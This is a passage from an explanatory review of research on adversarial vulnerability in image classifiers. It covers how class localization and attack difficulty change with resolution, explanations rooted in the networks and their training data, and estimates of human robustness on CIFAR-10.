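Most measurements of image geometry use MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how localization and vulnerability change with resolution. They shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes, so the content stayed the same while the number of pixels varied. They used three datasets:

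- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

To measure localization, they enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. If the box has volume V, the localization rate is λ = −ln V/n, so V = e^(−λn). The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ).

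| Dataset | Class average, 32 × 32 | Class average, 64 × 64 | Class average, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.35 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.26 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 1.87 |

For VegSeed, the average side falls from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.05 at the highest. The volume of a class therefore shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of pixels grows, probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike.

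At these rates, the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative for such images. The bound needs a cap U on the density of a class, and a class inside a box of volume V has a U of at least 1/V. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so with λ = 1.82, U is at least e^22,364. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 84, but a budget of 55.4 is already enough to turn every possible image into the same grey square. The attacks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe as typical correspond to ℓ2 changes of about 0.1 to 1.1 at this size, and attacking even their most robust VegSeed network took a change of only about 2.9.

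The estimate of λ is rough. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than pixel values, so the estimate uses at least 30,000 images per class, generated by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. A VegSeed class has only 300 originals, and new photographs might fall outside its box. The class may also fill only a small part of the box, which would make the true λ higher. But these errors would have to be enormous for the bound to be informative at a budget of 2.9. λ would have to be below about 0.0024, with box sides averaging 99.8% of the full range.

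Localization at this scale is still not evidence that the classes are well separated. At 64 × 64, the box around the whole VegSeed dataset has a rate of 1.35, so most of the localization is common to all the photographs. For ResynthDB, the class average is only 0.15 higher than the rate for the whole dataset. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to assess for real images, so Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition remains untested.

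### Sharper images are easier to attack

If localization made robustness possible, one might expect higher resolution to help. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the opposite. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions and the three datasets. Each network either had no defence or used adversarial training, JPEG compression or a denoiser. They attacked every network with PGD and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These are the results for the most robust network in each case, with the ℓ2 length that corresponds to each mean squared change:

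| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 6 to 23. Attacks got easier in the sense that each pixel needed to change less, although the total length of the change grew. The drop was largest for ResynthDB, where the clues that identify a generator are probably faint.

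A classifier can avoid this loss at higher resolution. As with the enlarged digits, it can average each 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 image and pass the result to a network trained at 64 × 64. If the small VegSeed network withstands changes of up to 2.9, the combined classifier withstands changes about four times as large, up to about 11.5, whereas the best VegSeed network trained directly at 256 × 256 failed at 3.8. The combined classifier would usually be less accurate on unaltered images, because the smaller networks typically were. But since such a classifier is possible, the extra vulnerability comes from what the larger networks learn from fine detail, not from a geometric limit on all classifiers.

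Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. They proved that if every label occupies at least a fixed share v of the unit cube, aiming for a chosen label adds at most about √(ln(1/v)/π) to the distance in the cube bound. For fifteen labels of equal volume this is 0.93, which becomes negligible relative to √n as n grows. In their experiments, a targeted attack on the most robust VegSeed network needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The trend was similar for Food-30 but uneven for ResynthDB. The theorem relies on the same density cap as the cube bound, so it cannot explain a trend in localized images.

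### Explanations in the networks and their training

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes from geometry, the data or the networks. An explanation based on the networks appeared in March 2026. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, altered it until the network was confident, and repeated this many times. They then computed the effective dimension of the results,

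(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

where each λᵢ is here the variance of the samples along one principal direction. This equals n if the samples vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary along a single line.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class region had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, while the real photographs in a class had an effective dimension of about 10. Salvatore and colleagues concluded that each class region fills so much of the image space that every picture lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions of lower dimension. The regions of the most robust networks still had an average dimension of about 250, and a few samples from their lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

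The correlation is partly built into the method. Random noise already has an effective dimension close to 3,072, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the altered samples keep nearly the same dimension. A high value is then mainly another measure of how easily the network is fooled by slightly altered noise. Salvatore and colleagues also offer a toy model in which the class region is an ellipsoid, and the squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises. But even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget.

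Too little training data may also explain low robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples exponential in the dimension d. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary hidden rule assigns a label to each pattern of these coordinates. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only this sign is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase the sign. A robust classifier needs the hidden rule, which can be learned from the examples only for the patterns they contain. When d = 23, there are 4.2 million patterns, so training on 50,000 examples gives a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the possible rules.

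Photographs are not this extreme, but Prach and Lampert found related behaviour in CIFAR-10. Networks could classify the images well using only directions that hold a tiny share of the variance, and a small attack can overwhelm those directions. Networks built for robustness could fit their training images robustly and failed mainly on new ones, which is consistent with the gains Prach and Lampert measured from extra training data.

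Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, also point to directions with little variance, but blame the training algorithm. Suppose wing length separates most birds from insects, and the presence of a beak distinguishes the rest. Wing length varies much more, so gradient descent learns to use it quickly and takes far longer to make full use of the beak. Training often stops when the boundary is accurate but still too close to some of the data. The paper's theorems cover only logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In its experiments, training for a very long time and using optimisation methods that correct for unequal variances each improved robustness without adversarial training, though batch normalisation, a common network component, hindered the gains.

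### What human vision can prove

Pal and colleagues and Prach and Lampert both cite human vision as evidence that a robust classifier of photographs exists. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the best test of how robust people are on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark. They first asked how far bigger networks and more data could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with formulas such as

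loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and data shrink the first two terms but leave E unchanged. If generated images are as good as real ones, the formula gives the plateau near 90% accuracy under attack mentioned earlier. That plateau is an extrapolation for one family of networks and one training recipe, so it is not a limit on other classifiers.

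To find out why the predicted ceiling was below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three people labelled about 64% of these correctly on average, and did much better on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

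Many of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of four raters (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of that class. The assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label therefore fails on about 7% of the test set.

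Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The 79.5% figure may be too high, because finding one invalid image within the budget does not show that the network would withstand every change that leaves the original object visible.

The human figures are also uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes perfect performance on 7,371 images they never saw. More importantly, the attack targeted the network. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, and an attack designed for people might fool them much more often. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs, made by attacking robust networks, also misled people. So 90.5% is best read as human accuracy under an attack designed for a network,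 and human robust accuracy at this budget could be lower.

Even so, a gap of 17 points on the valid images is hard to attribute to the data alone. A later paper, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also reports persistent differences between human and machine vision under black-box attacks, which need no access to a network's internals. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate there by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Making networks see more like people may not be enough to close the gap. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between their similarity to human vision and their robustness under AutoAttack.

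### What the geometric explanation keeps

Defenders of the geometric explanation can reply that the theorems are conditional and that none of this evidence contradicts them. Pal and colleagues agree that the earlier impossibility results hold for data that are spread out enough. Their first theorem is also a geometric limit, because it rules out robust classifiers whenever localization is absent.

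Localization also exempts a class from only some of the limits. The cube bound requires a cap on density, but limits based on the error region require concentration of measure, which a localized class can have. The earlier example of dark grey images with faint noise is both localized and concentrated. Its localization rate is about 3.2, higher than that of any class Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured, yet if a classifier mislabels even 2% of those images, nearly all the others are very close to a mislabeled one.

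Partial concentration could matter for photographs in the same way. The slow-growing half-spaces found on CIFAR-10 show that errors can be placed where few other images are close to them, but a trained network's errors may lie across directions in which the images are much more concentrated. The isoperimetric conditions hold exactly for Gaussian noise added to a single photograph, and in that setting Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of real networks were about as far away as the inequality allows.
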